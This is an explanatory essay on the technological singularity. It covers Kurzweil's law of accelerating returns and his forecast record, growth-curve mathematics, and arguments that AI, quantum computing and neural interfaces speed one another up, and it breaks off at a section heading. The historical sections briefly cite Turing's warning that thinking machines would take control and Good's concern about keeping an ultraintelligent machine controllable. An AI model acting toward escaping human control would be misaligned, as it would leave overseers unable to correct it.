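# The technological singularity as a convergence of AI, quantum computing and neural interfaces, and whether progress is accelerating

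## What "singularity" means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which technology changes faster than people can follow, predict or control. For most of its history, the idea was discussed mainly by mathematicians, science-fiction writers and futurists, who usually placed that point decades ahead. In 2026, several leaders of technology companies said it had arrived. Elon Musk declared in January that "we have entered the singularity", and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed in July (Kahn, *Welcome to the singularity*, 2026). In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told finance officials in Bangkok that "the singularity is here" (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, was more cautious and placed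 humanity "in the foothills of the singularity".

The payments company Stripe (2026) told its investors in August that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". Kahn quotes the line as a statement that the world had entered the singularity, but the founders, Patrick and John Collison, were describing a decision about how to run a company, and they conceded that the term is fuzzy. They based the decision on a break in long-run trends, above all a jump in the rate at which people start firms. Kahn reports that incorporations through Atlas, Stripe's service for forming Delaware companies, more than doubled, and new sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50% in a year. The Nasdaq Economic Institute, using US Census Bureau data, found 20% more one-person firms since 2025 and little change in the formation of larger ones. These figures are decent evidence that AI tools make it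 easier to start a business alone, but they are much weaker evidence about the pace of technology in general, and Stripe's customers are not a random sample of the economy.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, had already objected in July that nobody making these claims had defined the word. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he went through the proposed definitions and found that none had been met. For instance, people can still switch the systems off, and nobody has merged with a machine. Accounts of Clark's lecture support his complaint because they define the word differently. In Kahn's account, Clark meant the moment when AI speeds up science beyond what people can keep up with. In Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), a news-agency item based on Reuters,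 the singularity is AI development outpacing human control. These conditions differ because people might lose track of a technology that they could still shut down.

### From Henry Adams to Ray Kurzweil

Histories of the idea usually begin in the 1950s, but Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, start half a century earlier with the American historian Henry Adams, who had the idea before the term existed. In *A Law of Acceleration*, Adams (1904) measured progress by coal, estimating that the world's output of coal power had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against steamships. A traveller in 1905 could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and halving that once a decade gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough. At this pace, he wrote, every American who lived into the year 2000 "would know how to control unlimited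 power".

Five years later, Adams (1909) replaced doubling with squaring in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. He divided history into phases, each moving at the square of the previous phase's speed (his illustrative values were 6, 36 and 1,296) and lasting the square root of its length. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would be followed by an electric phase of about seventeen and a half years and an "ethereal" phase of about four, which would bring human thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, the date would move to about 2025. These results depend on the unit of time. In months, the mechanical phase lasts 3,600, whose square root is 60, so the electric phase shrinks to five years. Adams treated the figures as tentative and left open whether a long standstill or a transformation would follow.

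The word "singularity" enters this history through Ulam's account of a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial to his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled them discussing the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human life could not continue in its familiar form. The phrasing is Ulam's, and he did not date the conversation or make clear which of them had used the term.

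Adams did not have superhuman machines in mind, and apparently neither did von Neumann, but Alan Turing did. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, dates his warning that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control to 1951. It dates a first version of the argument that made the idea famous to 1959. That argument came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design a better one, and Good held that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention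 people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good had answered the objection that building a machine with merely human intelligence is pointless because people can produce human brains far more cheaply. He replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, it was fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. He expected the ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and to learn like a child, from positive and negative reinforcement. Until it existed, he thought, the best intellectual feats would come from people and machines working very closely together. He called it unquestionable that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, but this would happen only if further improvements did not become so much harder to find that the gains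 dwindled.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, made "singularity" the name for this idea. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The text that became widely known was *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper he wrote ten years later for a NASA symposium (Vinge, 1993). It tied the singularity to greater-than-human intelligence and gave four ways in which that might arise. Computers might become awake and superhumanly intelligent, or large networks and their users might do so as a whole. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users would count as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the natural intellect. None of the four involves a quantum computer. Vinge said he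 would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge argued that better minds would speed up progress, just as humans had outpaced evolution. Natural selection tests things in the world, while people can run "what if" in their heads thousands of times faster, and superhuman minds would be faster still. He also thought amplifying human intelligence might be easier than building "pure AI", because in people the hardest development problems are already solved. He wrote that the runaway would never start if designers could not automate the growing complexity of their own work, and that the sign of this would be hardware performance beginning to level off in the early 2000s.

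Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularised the term with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In Fisher and Severini's summary, the book argues that individual technologies level off but new ones replace them, so overall progress stays exponential. Kurzweil projects that this will lead to a merger of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s.

### Infinity, horizon and merger

This history has left the word with three meanings that people regularly confuse. The mathematical one is the strictest. A formula has a singularity where it stops giving a finite value, as 1/x does at zero, and a growth curve has one if it reaches infinity at a finite date. Most steep curves never do. Suppose that some quantity starts at 2 and that time moves in equal steps:

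| Growth | Rule | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Exponential | double | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Super-exponential | square | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 4,294,967,296 |
| Singular | 10/(5 − t) at step t | 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 | 10 | infinite |
| S-curve | almost doubles, then slows towards a ceiling of 20 | 2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 12.8 | 15.6 |

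Linear growth adds the same amount at each step. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so its doubling time is constant. Repeated squaring is super-exponential because the percentage itself rises. Starting from 2, the increase is 100% in the first step, 300% in the second and 1,500% in the third. The results become enormous but are always finite, including the square of 1,296, which Adams described as "a straight line to infinity" and which equals 1,679,616.

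The hyperbola 10/(5 − t) grows slowly at first and only catches up with the linear row after four steps. But each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Going from 2 to 4 takes two and a half steps, and going from 4 to 8 takes one and a quarter. These shrinking intervals add up to exactly five steps, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the fifth step ends. This happens because the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself, as you would expect from a strong feedback loop, where each improvement makes the next one faster or larger. Since nothing physical becomes infinite, even a hyperbolic trend that fits past data well must break before the date when the formula reaches infinity.

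The S-curve, or logistic curve, in the table almost doubles in its first step, and an observer with only two or three rough measurements could easily mistake it for an exponential. The shapes differ in whether their percentage growth holds steady, rises or falls, and the size of the latest number is of little help in telling them apart.

Vinge used "singularity" to mean a horizon, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The image comes from astrophysics. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* explains that a singularity there is a point where gravity is so strong that the equations describing spacetime stop making sense, and that light cannot escape from close by. It adds that Vinge may not have intended a strict analogy. Yudkowsky (2007), a theorist of AI risk, illustrated the strong version of the claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the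 world chess champion. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. On this view, the future after smarter-than-human minds is likewise absolutely unpredictable. The example doesn't prove that, because a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still correctly bet that Deep Blue will win. A horizon also doesn't require infinite growth, or even very fast growth, if the new minds are strange enough.

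Most readers take Kurzweil's singularity to mean the merger of people with machines. That merger could happen at any speed. It also fits poorly with the idea of a horizon beyond which humans cannot follow events, because people who had merged with machines would be able to follow them. Kahn notes that Musk and Altman have both spoken of merging as a way to keep control of superintelligent machines. Vinge had hoped for something similar but became unsure that amplified humans would be any safer, since they would keep their evolved rivalry.

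Yudkowsky also argued that the claims behind the singularity support one another in their mild forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. These claims are that change accelerates, that the future beyond superhuman minds is strange, and that intelligence can improve itself. Anyone who extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as far as 2099 assumes that the future is predictable and that superhuman minds would not speed up progress. If progress stayed perfectly exponential through the arrival of such minds, that would be evidence against an intelligence explosion. The declarations of 2026 fit none of the meanings of "singularity" exactly. Stripe's describes a bend in business statistics. Clark's comes closest to the horizon meaning, and adds a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers make discoveries that lead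 to better AI.

### Qubits and brain-computer interfaces

Some versions of the singularity also rely on quantum computing and neural interfaces. An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, such as single ions or tiny superconducting circuits, which can be in a weighted combination of 0 and 1. The weights, called amplitudes, determine how likely each result is when someone reads the qubit. Describing n qubits can take 2ⁿ amplitudes. For 300 qubits, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but reading the qubits yields only 300 ordinary bits. An algorithm benefits from a quantum computer only if it makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out, which researchers know how to do for only some problems. Qubits are also easily disturbed, so engineers spread one unit of information, called a logical qubit, across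 many physical qubits to find and correct errors.

A brain-computer interface, or neural interface, connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. Surgeons can put electrodes into the brain or on its surface, or a cap can hold them against the scalp. Electrodes closer to individual nerve cells generally pick up a more detailed signal. Software learns which patterns of activity go with which intention, such as moving a hand to the left, and turns them into cursor movements or text. To write signals, electrodes deliver small currents that make nearby cells fire. Vinge guessed in 1993 that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. He thought that adding a fast channel on top of the existing senses would be vastly harder.

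### Four views and four questions

Kurzweil and his followers expect steady exponential progress to end in a merger of people and machines. Advocates of convergence hold that AI, quantum computing and neural interfaces speed one another up. Those who follow Good think AI can set off runaway progress without the other two, through recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI systems help people build better AI systems, which then help build better ones still. Others, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect no singularity. They treat AI as a "normal technology" that will change work a great deal without leaving people behind.

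What quantum computing does for AI matters most to the convergence view, which loses one of its three technologies if the answer is "very little". What neural interfaces add to intelligence also matters to that view, and even more to Kurzweil, because merging humans with machines requires a useful connection between them. Kurzweil's claim of exponential progress also rests on whether technology has been speeding up, which is hard to test because the answer depends on what one counts. The last question is whether AI now speeds up its own development. Good's successors need only this to be true, and it is also where the sceptics' position is most vulnerable. Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), defends the normal-technology framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, giving recursive self-improvement as his example.

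## The case for exponential progress and a merger of people with machines

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argues that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for the next, so the process keeps speeding up. DNA, for instance, gave living things a way to record the results of evolutionary experiments, and later changes came faster. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution that works in the same way. His contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) gives the example of computers. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004 they were using computers to work out many details of the next generation. The law of accelerating returns is his claim that this feedback loop makes progress exponential. He adds a second loop, in which people spend more on improving computers as they become more cost-effective,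 and this raises the growth rate itself.

Kurzweil thinks people overlook all this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. Few people noticed when the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, but everybody noticed a decade later when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same length of time. He estimated in 2001 that the rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The total is 20,460 years if each decade runs at the rate it reaches by its end, with ten years at twice the 2000 rate, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. The assumption that progress has a single rate matters more than this difference. Kurzweil infers the rate from the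 shrinking gaps between milestones, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, and the gaps depend on which milestones he picks.

### One S-curve after another

Exponential growth usually ends. Kurzweil himself gives the example of rabbits that reach a new habitat and multiply until food and space become scarce. He accepts that each technology meets such a limit, but expects engineers to start a new S-curve as the old one nears its ceiling.

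Computing is his main example. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, but in 2001 he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century. The trend continued through five kinds of hardware, from the electromechanical machines used for the US censuses of 1890 and 1900 to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits.

Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, extends the record to 2023. The chart starts in 1939, and he writes that rougher estimates for older machines take the trend back at least to the 1880s. He puts the doubling time at about sixteen months, after inflation. By 2023, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, when his previous singularity book came out. On the radio programme Science Friday, he said the record runs from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar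 in 1939 to 135 billion in the latest entry. He called this a 75-quadrillionfold increase, but the two numbers give about 19 quadrillion, close to the 20 quadrillion in The New Republic's *The Prophet*. That is 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every eighteen or nineteen months. Few technological trends have been so steep for so long, and this record is Kurzweil's best evidence.

A chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential only under certain conditions. If each kind of hardware improves a thousandfold and then stalls, and a successor takes over every fifteen years, the whole chain doubles about every eighteen months. But if successors take longer and longer to arrive, or each raises the ceiling by a smaller factor than the last, the chain becomes one large S-curve. Kurzweil counted at least four successful handovers in computing by 2001. That is a fair reason to expect a fifth, but a much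 weaker reason to expect the trend to last indefinitely. Kurzweil wrote only that the physical limits of matter and energy would be unimportant this century, not that the trend would never end.

His argument needs a successor to the integrated circuit, but any successor would do, and he gives quantum computing no role except as one candidate. His case would therefore hold even if quantum computers never did anything useful for AI. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and listed several replacements, including three-dimensional silicon chips, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing. He favoured circuits built from carbon nanotubes. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) still called them the "best bet" and put quantum computing at the end of a long list of alternatives. Neither nanotubes nor qubits took over. The newest machines on updated versions of his chart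 are Nvidia graphics processors, which are silicon integrated circuits that do many calculations in parallel.

### Steeper than exponential but never infinite

In 2001, Kurzweil charted the computing power per dollar of 49 machines on a logarithmic scale. Exponential growth makes a straight line on such a scale, but his line curved upwards. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by his reckoning it was doubling every year around 2000. He concluded that the growth was double-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

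He backed this with a small model. Let V be computing power per unit of cost and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and new knowledge arrives at a rate proportional to V. Twice the knowledge therefore gives computers twice as powerful, which add knowledge twice as fast, and the result is exponential growth. Kurzweil then lets spending on computers, N, grow exponentially as well, and makes new knowledge arrive in proportion to N times V. The growth rate of W is now proportional to N, so it rises exponentially too. (The solution printed in the essay has an exponent that grows only with the square of time, which is a slip. The curve he fitted to the data is a true double exponential.)

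Growth in this model stays finite at every date, as Kurzweil has always insisted. In the 2024 book he calls "singularity" a metaphor for people's present inability to comprehend the change. He defended finite growth in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Ord (2026) reports in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A common model of runaway growth has some ability A increase at a rate proportional to a power of A, and any power above one makes A infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil thought it more plausible that A increases at a rate proportional to A × log A. This would happen if, for example, A were the number of researchers and each one's contribution were proportional to the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn from their colleagues. Under this rule A takes the same time to square itself however large it is, so it never becomes infinite.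 Kurzweil preferred it because he could not see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out that A × log A occupies a narrow zone in equations of this kind, although the zone widens considerably once each round of improvement takes a definite time. Slight diminishing returns would push growth out of this zone. Diminishing returns could also slow ordinary exponential growth. If twice the computing power brings less than twice the new knowledge, and spending doesn't make up the difference, Kurzweil's first loop produces slower than exponential growth.

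The record since 2001 supports an exponential much better than a double exponential. Kurzweil's fitted curve implied that computing power per dollar would rise about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, but he later put the increase at 11,200-fold. That is one doubling every sixteen months, compared with the twelve months he gave in 2001, when he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. He also forecast in 2001 that $1,000 would buy the capacity of a human brain (2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by his estimate) in about 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a critical essay, uses Kurzweil's own data to put the shortfall at a factor of a hundred, and the figure he gave on the radio is consistent with that. At one doubling every sixteen months, closing the gap would take about nine years.

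Kurzweil has since lowered his estimate of the brain to 10¹⁴ operations per second or less, according to an extract from the 2024 book on the Vietnamese news site Znews. On that estimate, $1,000 did buy a brain's worth of computing by 2023, but it would not have on his earlier one. The lower figure may well be right, since nobody knows the true number. Kurzweil warned in 2001 that other estimates were possible, and he argued that errors of this size would shift his dates by only a few years. The growth rate matters more over long periods. His 2001 curve gives more than 10²⁴ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2045. Sixteen-month doublings from the 2023 level give about 10¹⁹, which *Halfway to the Singularity* treats as the most one could hope for.

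### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil expects the merger to begin after AI reaches human level, which he has predicted for 2029 since 1999. His test is a strict version of Turing's, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. He has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In the 2024 book he notes that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, since no human solves every mathematical problem instantly. A 2018 survey of AI experts put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060, but by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2029, and it later touched 2026, three years before Kurzweil's date.

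Kurzweil expects the next step in the 2030s, when nanobots, robots no bigger than blood cells, would enter the brain through its capillaries, without surgery. They would connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain that does most abstract thinking, to simulated neurons in the cloud. He compares the effect to the last time our ancestors gained more neocortex, about two million years ago. A monkey watching a film can see that people are talking, but it cannot follow the dialogue or work out that metal armour means the Middle Ages. He expects extended minds to grasp things that are similarly beyond us. The skull would not limit their growth, and their artificial parts would run far faster than neurons, which work at a few hundred cycles per second, while digital circuits work at several billion. By 2045 he expects this to have expanded human intelligence millions of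 times over, which is what he means by the singularity. He worries less than others about losing control of AI because he expects it to become an extension of people rather than a competitor.

In the *Znews* extract, Kurzweil estimates that such an interface needs millions to tens of millions of simultaneous connections. He argues that only the top layers of the neocortex need to communicate with the cloud, because much of the brain's computation happens in deeper layers and some of it, such as regulating digestion, has nothing to do with thought. This explains why his estimate is far below the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, but not why it is ten million rather than a hundred thousand or a billion. Even the low end is about a thousand times the 1,024 electrodes that Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put into its first patient. An American military research programme that he mentions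 aims to record from a million neurons but to stimulate only 100,000. The neuroscientist David Linden has objected that the spaces in the brain are too small for nanobots to move through. Kurzweil nonetheless joined Subsense, a start-up that hopes to reach the brain with inhaled nanoparticles, in September 2026 (Oreskovic, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, 2026).

Kurzweil's figure for expanded intelligence is even less precise. The critical chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as promising a billionfold increase by 2045, a thousand times more than the millionfold in his 2024 book. Both figures treat intelligence as computing capacity, although he wrote in 2001 that capacity was necessary but not sufficient for human-level ability. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, traces the 2045 date to a comparison of the computing done by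 machines with that done by all human brains, and finds that he counted the hardware made in one year instead of all the hardware in use. AI Impacts also could not see why the changes he expected in the early 2030s would not already count as a profound disruption. The 2024 book keeps the 2045 date, even though hardware has improved much more slowly than he projected in 2001.

### From computers to everything else

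In 2001 Kurzweil claimed that the law applied to "all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". By 2024 he had narrowed it to the claim that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. The narrower version has better support, but a merger with machines also depends on things it doesn't cover, namely surgery or nanotechnology, medicine and an understanding of the brain. His mathematical model doesn't cover them either, because its variable W represents only knowledge of how to build computers.

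Kurzweil answers that cheap computing opens up other fields, and AI is a strong example. He recalls visiting Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of an early neural network called the Perceptron, in 1964. Rosenblatt told him that adding more layers would overcome the network's weaknesses, though he had not yet tried it. For decades, many-layered networks needed more computing power than anyone could afford. Between 1969 and 2016, computing power per dollar rose about 2.8 billion times, and networks with a hundred layers became practical. In 2001, Kurzweil had ranked this route to AI below scanning the brain and copying its design, which he called the "most compelling scenario."

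Biology fits the pattern less well. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by about 99.997% since 2005, which looks like a computing trend. But Linden argues that Kurzweil confuses collecting biological data with understanding biology, and that the data may grow exponentially while insight grows linearly. In 1999 Kurzweil forecast that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019, but in the United States it was about 79 that year. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, later questioned whether software and brain science could keep pace with hardware. Exponentially cheaper computing speeds up a field when calculation is what holds it back, but helps much less when the delay lies in experiments on living bodies.

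### How the dated forecasts have fared

Kurzweil has published enough dated forecasts for others to check. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford who studies AI forecasting, split the 1999 book's picture of 2019 into 105 predictions and asked volunteers from an online forum to score them. Of the 46 who signed up, 34 returned scores and 24 scored every prediction. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the totals:

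| Verdict on the forecasts for 2019 | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

The forecasts for 2009 had done considerably better in an earlier round. Many readers of the forum take the singularity seriously, so hostility probably doesn't explain the low marks. But the volunteers were self-selected, and the failures are not independent, since one wrong assumption about displays could make a whole group of forecasts fail. Kurzweil lost many points on virtual reality, for example by predicting phone calls with three-dimensional images so lifelike that people could not tell whether the caller was in the room. He had already been too early on this subject when he wrote that computers would "disappear" by 2009 and that glasses and contact lenses would project images straight onto the retina.

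Kurzweil has marked his own forecasts more generously. A reader's comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the results of the earlier round, lists reasons why scorers differ. They may split a paragraph into different numbers of predictions, or disagree about how exact a date has to be. "People use X" might mean that everybody does, most people do, or somebody somewhere does. IEEE Spectrum, in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, also found his record hard to score. Some of the forecasts for 2019 can be counted as correct if read generously, but probably not the half that the volunteers marked plainly false. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has held up much better than his forecasts about medicine or virtual reality. This is roughly what one would expect if his law holds for computing but only partly for everything else.

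Some critics suspect a personal motive behind the dates. The Maes–Garreau claim, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, is that forecasters tend to place the technology that would save them from death just within their own lifetimes. Honigmann, reviewing the 2024 book for *The Spectator*, remarks that Kurzweil, born in 1948, feels the timelines acutely. Kurzweil hopes that medicine will soon extend life by decades, giving people time to benefit from further extensions. He would be 97 in 2045, beyond an ordinary lifespan, but the advances he expects before then would come early enough to help him.

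Armstrong and Sotala tested the suspicion in 2012 on a larger sample of 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI. They found no tendency for the dates to cluster near the end of the forecasters' expected lives. Experts and amateurs alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away, and the same was true of forecasts that had already failed. Kurzweil does not fit this pattern well, because in 1999 he placed human-level AI thirty years away and he has not moved the date since.

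## The case that AI, quantum computing and neural interfaces reinforce one another

Quantum computing hardly matters to Kurzweil's argument, and neural interfaces matter mostly at the end. Advocates of convergence treat both as causes of the singularity alongside AI, and expect the three together to have a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. The idea of convergence is older than this grouping, and an influential early version listed four technologies.

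### A list that keeps changing

In *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report for the US National Science Foundation, Roco and Bainbridge (2002) proposed combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and new technologies based on cognitive science. They appealed to the "unity of nature" and promised greater human abilities, higher national productivity and a better quality of life. The report had no separate heading for AI or quantum computing.

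*Progress in convergence* (Bainbridge and Roco, 2006) traced the idea to a conference in 2000, whose report described the new ability to measure and arrange matter on the nanoscale as revolutionising science. That ability does help other fields, since people who can arrange matter that finely can build better chips, drugs and electrodes. But those fields need not help nanotechnology in return, and better drugs, for example, may do nothing to improve it.

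In *How the Combination of AI, Quantum & Brain Interfaces will Change Us*, the futurist Olaf Groth and his co-authors Straube and Glatz urge readers to look beyond AI to the "nexus" of the three technologies. In Capgemini's *A conversation with Olaf Groth*, Groth suggests that applying AI and quantum computing together to materials science could "unlock cascades of technology capabilities", from better batteries to new sources of energy. That example leaves out neural interfaces, which he treats separately, as a field of about 500 organisations into which AI is spreading.

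Pelton's chapter *A Critical Crossroad*, in the anthology *Convergence: Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Computing*, lists AI, quantum computing and biological engineering together and invokes Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. It presents them as examples of acceleration but does not show that one accelerates another. The anthology as a whole focuses on only AI and quantum computing. The link it explains is that machine learning can help design better quantum computers, and it expresses the hope that the combined tools will eventually begin to improve themselves.

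The fullest statement of this case for general readers is Alsheryani's (2025) essay *Is it time for humans to merge with AI?*, published in the Emirati newspaper The National. It says that advances in AI, quantum computing and brain-machine interfaces drive the singularity. In the essay, AI surpasses human intelligence and then improves itself, while interfaces let people keep up with the machines and influence where they go. Quantum computing appears again only as an example of advanced hardware, alongside chips modelled on the brain, and Alsheryani does not explain what it would do for AI. The only feedback loop in the essay is AI improving AI, which is Good's argument. Quantum computing is a possible boost to that loop, and interfaces are a human response to it.

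Other writers list different technologies. OODA Loop's *The Tech Trinity* names AI, biotechnology and quantum technology, and describes brain-machine interfaces as a product of the three. McKinney's *7 innovations accelerating the technological singularity* includes both quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces. The writers seem to start with whichever technologies look most impressive and then look for links between them, whereas an argument based on those links would use them to decide which technologies to include.

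### Six possible links

Each of the three technologies could help the other two. These six links are easiest to judge in pairs, because a feedback loop between two technologies requires each to help the other. In *A.I. has fallen short of its promise*, Oh quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that AI "can accelerate quantum computing and quantum computing can accelerate AI".

AI can help quantum computing in three fairly concrete ways. Qubits drift, so engineers must keep recalibrating the pulses that control them, and a trained model can learn to do this. Nvidia released open AI models called Ising in April 2026 to speed up calibration, Quantum Zeitgeist reported. Models can also search for shorter circuits, the sequences of operations that a quantum computer carries out, which leave less time for errors. Finally, they can help with error correction, where software must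 use indirect measurements to identify errors before more of them pile up.

In the other direction, the oldest claim is that quantum computers would supply the computing power AI needs, taking over as transistors approach their physical limits. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, trace this claim to a 1998 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They also cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wrote in 2013 that the singularity would involve several technologies, including quantum computing. A more specific version of the claim is that quantum computers would carry out part of the training of AI models. They could also help indirectly, by simulating materials well enough for engineers to make better ordinary chips for AI to run on.

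Grabowska and Gunia reject the link. They mainly argue against the belief that quantum computers can perform hypercomputation, which means solving problems that no ordinary computer could solve however long it ran. They argue that physics rules this out because a finite space can hold only a finite amount of information and a measurement retrieves only part of what a quantum state contains. This argument is well supported, but convergence requires only that quantum computers make some step in building AI faster or cheaper, and Grabowska and Gunia accept that large speed-ups exist for particular problems. They conclude that superintelligence will not come *solely* from quantum technology, which few advocates of convergence would dispute. Their more relevant objection is that nobody has shown that running existing AI algorithms faster would produce general intelligence. Whether quantum computers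 can run those algorithms faster is a separate empirical question.

AI helps neural interfaces mainly by decoding brain signals, which are noisy and differ from person to person, so a fixed rule for translating them works badly. *A Review of Brain-Computer Interface Technologies* (2025) reports that deep learning can make the decoding much more accurate, and that adaptive software can keep adjusting to its user. In the Znews extract, Kurzweil describes how researchers funded by Facebook used AI in 2020 to match recordings from 250 electrodes to sample sentences. With a vocabulary of 250 words, the error rate was as low as 3%, though Facebook ended the project the next year. Kurzweil also expects AI to solve the engineering and neuroscience problems involved in making much smaller devices.

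The idea that neural interfaces would in turn speed up AI has the most ambitious advocates but the vaguest mechanism. *AI as IA* (2025), on the use of AI to augment human intellect, cites Elon Musk's ambition to develop interfaces that would ultimately yield "superhuman intelligence". Researchers who could exchange ideas with an AI system directly might build the next system sooner, but only if typing and reading are what hold them back. Brain recordings might also show how the brain computes and suggest new designs for AI, as Kurzweil hoped in 2001.

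*How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, a forum post, describes a loop in which better implants make engineers smarter, and those engineers build better implants. This is the clearest mechanism anyone proposes for interfaces, but it would work without AI or quantum computers. It would link interfaces to AI only if the smarter engineers also worked on AI.

The most direct proposal for improving neural interfaces with quantum technology is to use quantum sensors. AIDAQ's *From Quantum Sensors to Quantum Intelligence* (2026), the announcement of a talk in Berlin, describes optically pumped magnetometers, which use the quantum properties of atoms to detect the faint magnetic fields of active neurons without surgery. These sensors are not quantum computers, so they could succeed even if quantum computing failed. Another proposal is to decode neural signals on a quantum computer.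 A Mayo Clinic team used one to run a model that decodes the intention to move. This shows that such decoding is possible, but it would help interfaces only if it were better or faster than decoding on an ordinary computer.

The remaining proposal is that quantum computers could help find materials for neural interfaces. The Sociable combines a remark by the physicist John Preskill, that quantum computers may help people understand exotic materials, with the materials scientist Polina Anikeeva's point that interfaces need materials compatible with the brain. The magazine made this connection itself. It makes sense, but quantum simulation would have to find a material that ordinary methods would have missed.

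Academic work on the last link, from neural interfaces to quantum computing, is the closest thing to a research programme that joins all three technologies. In *Quantum Brain Networks*, Miranda, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) argue that human brains can be connected to quantum computers because interfaces can read data from the brain, and ordinary computers can both process those data with machine learning and control quantum computers over the internet. They imagine uses in medicine, gaming, art and cryptocurrency trading.

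Each step is true, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a person who types commands to a quantum computer is also connected to it through an ordinary one. The argument shows that a signal can pass along the chain, but not that the quantum computer gets any better as a result. *An approach to interfacing the brain with quantum computers* (2022), a follow-up by members of the same project, turned brain signals into instructions for a quantum processor, but tested this on a software simulation because the available hardware was too limited. The Next Web's article *What would happen if we connected the human brain to a quantum computer?* (2021) answered "Probably nothing", though it was more hopeful about other ways of using quantum mechanics in interfaces. Unless implants make physicists more capable, it is hard to see how neural interfaces would advance quantum computing.

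### What a feedback loop requires

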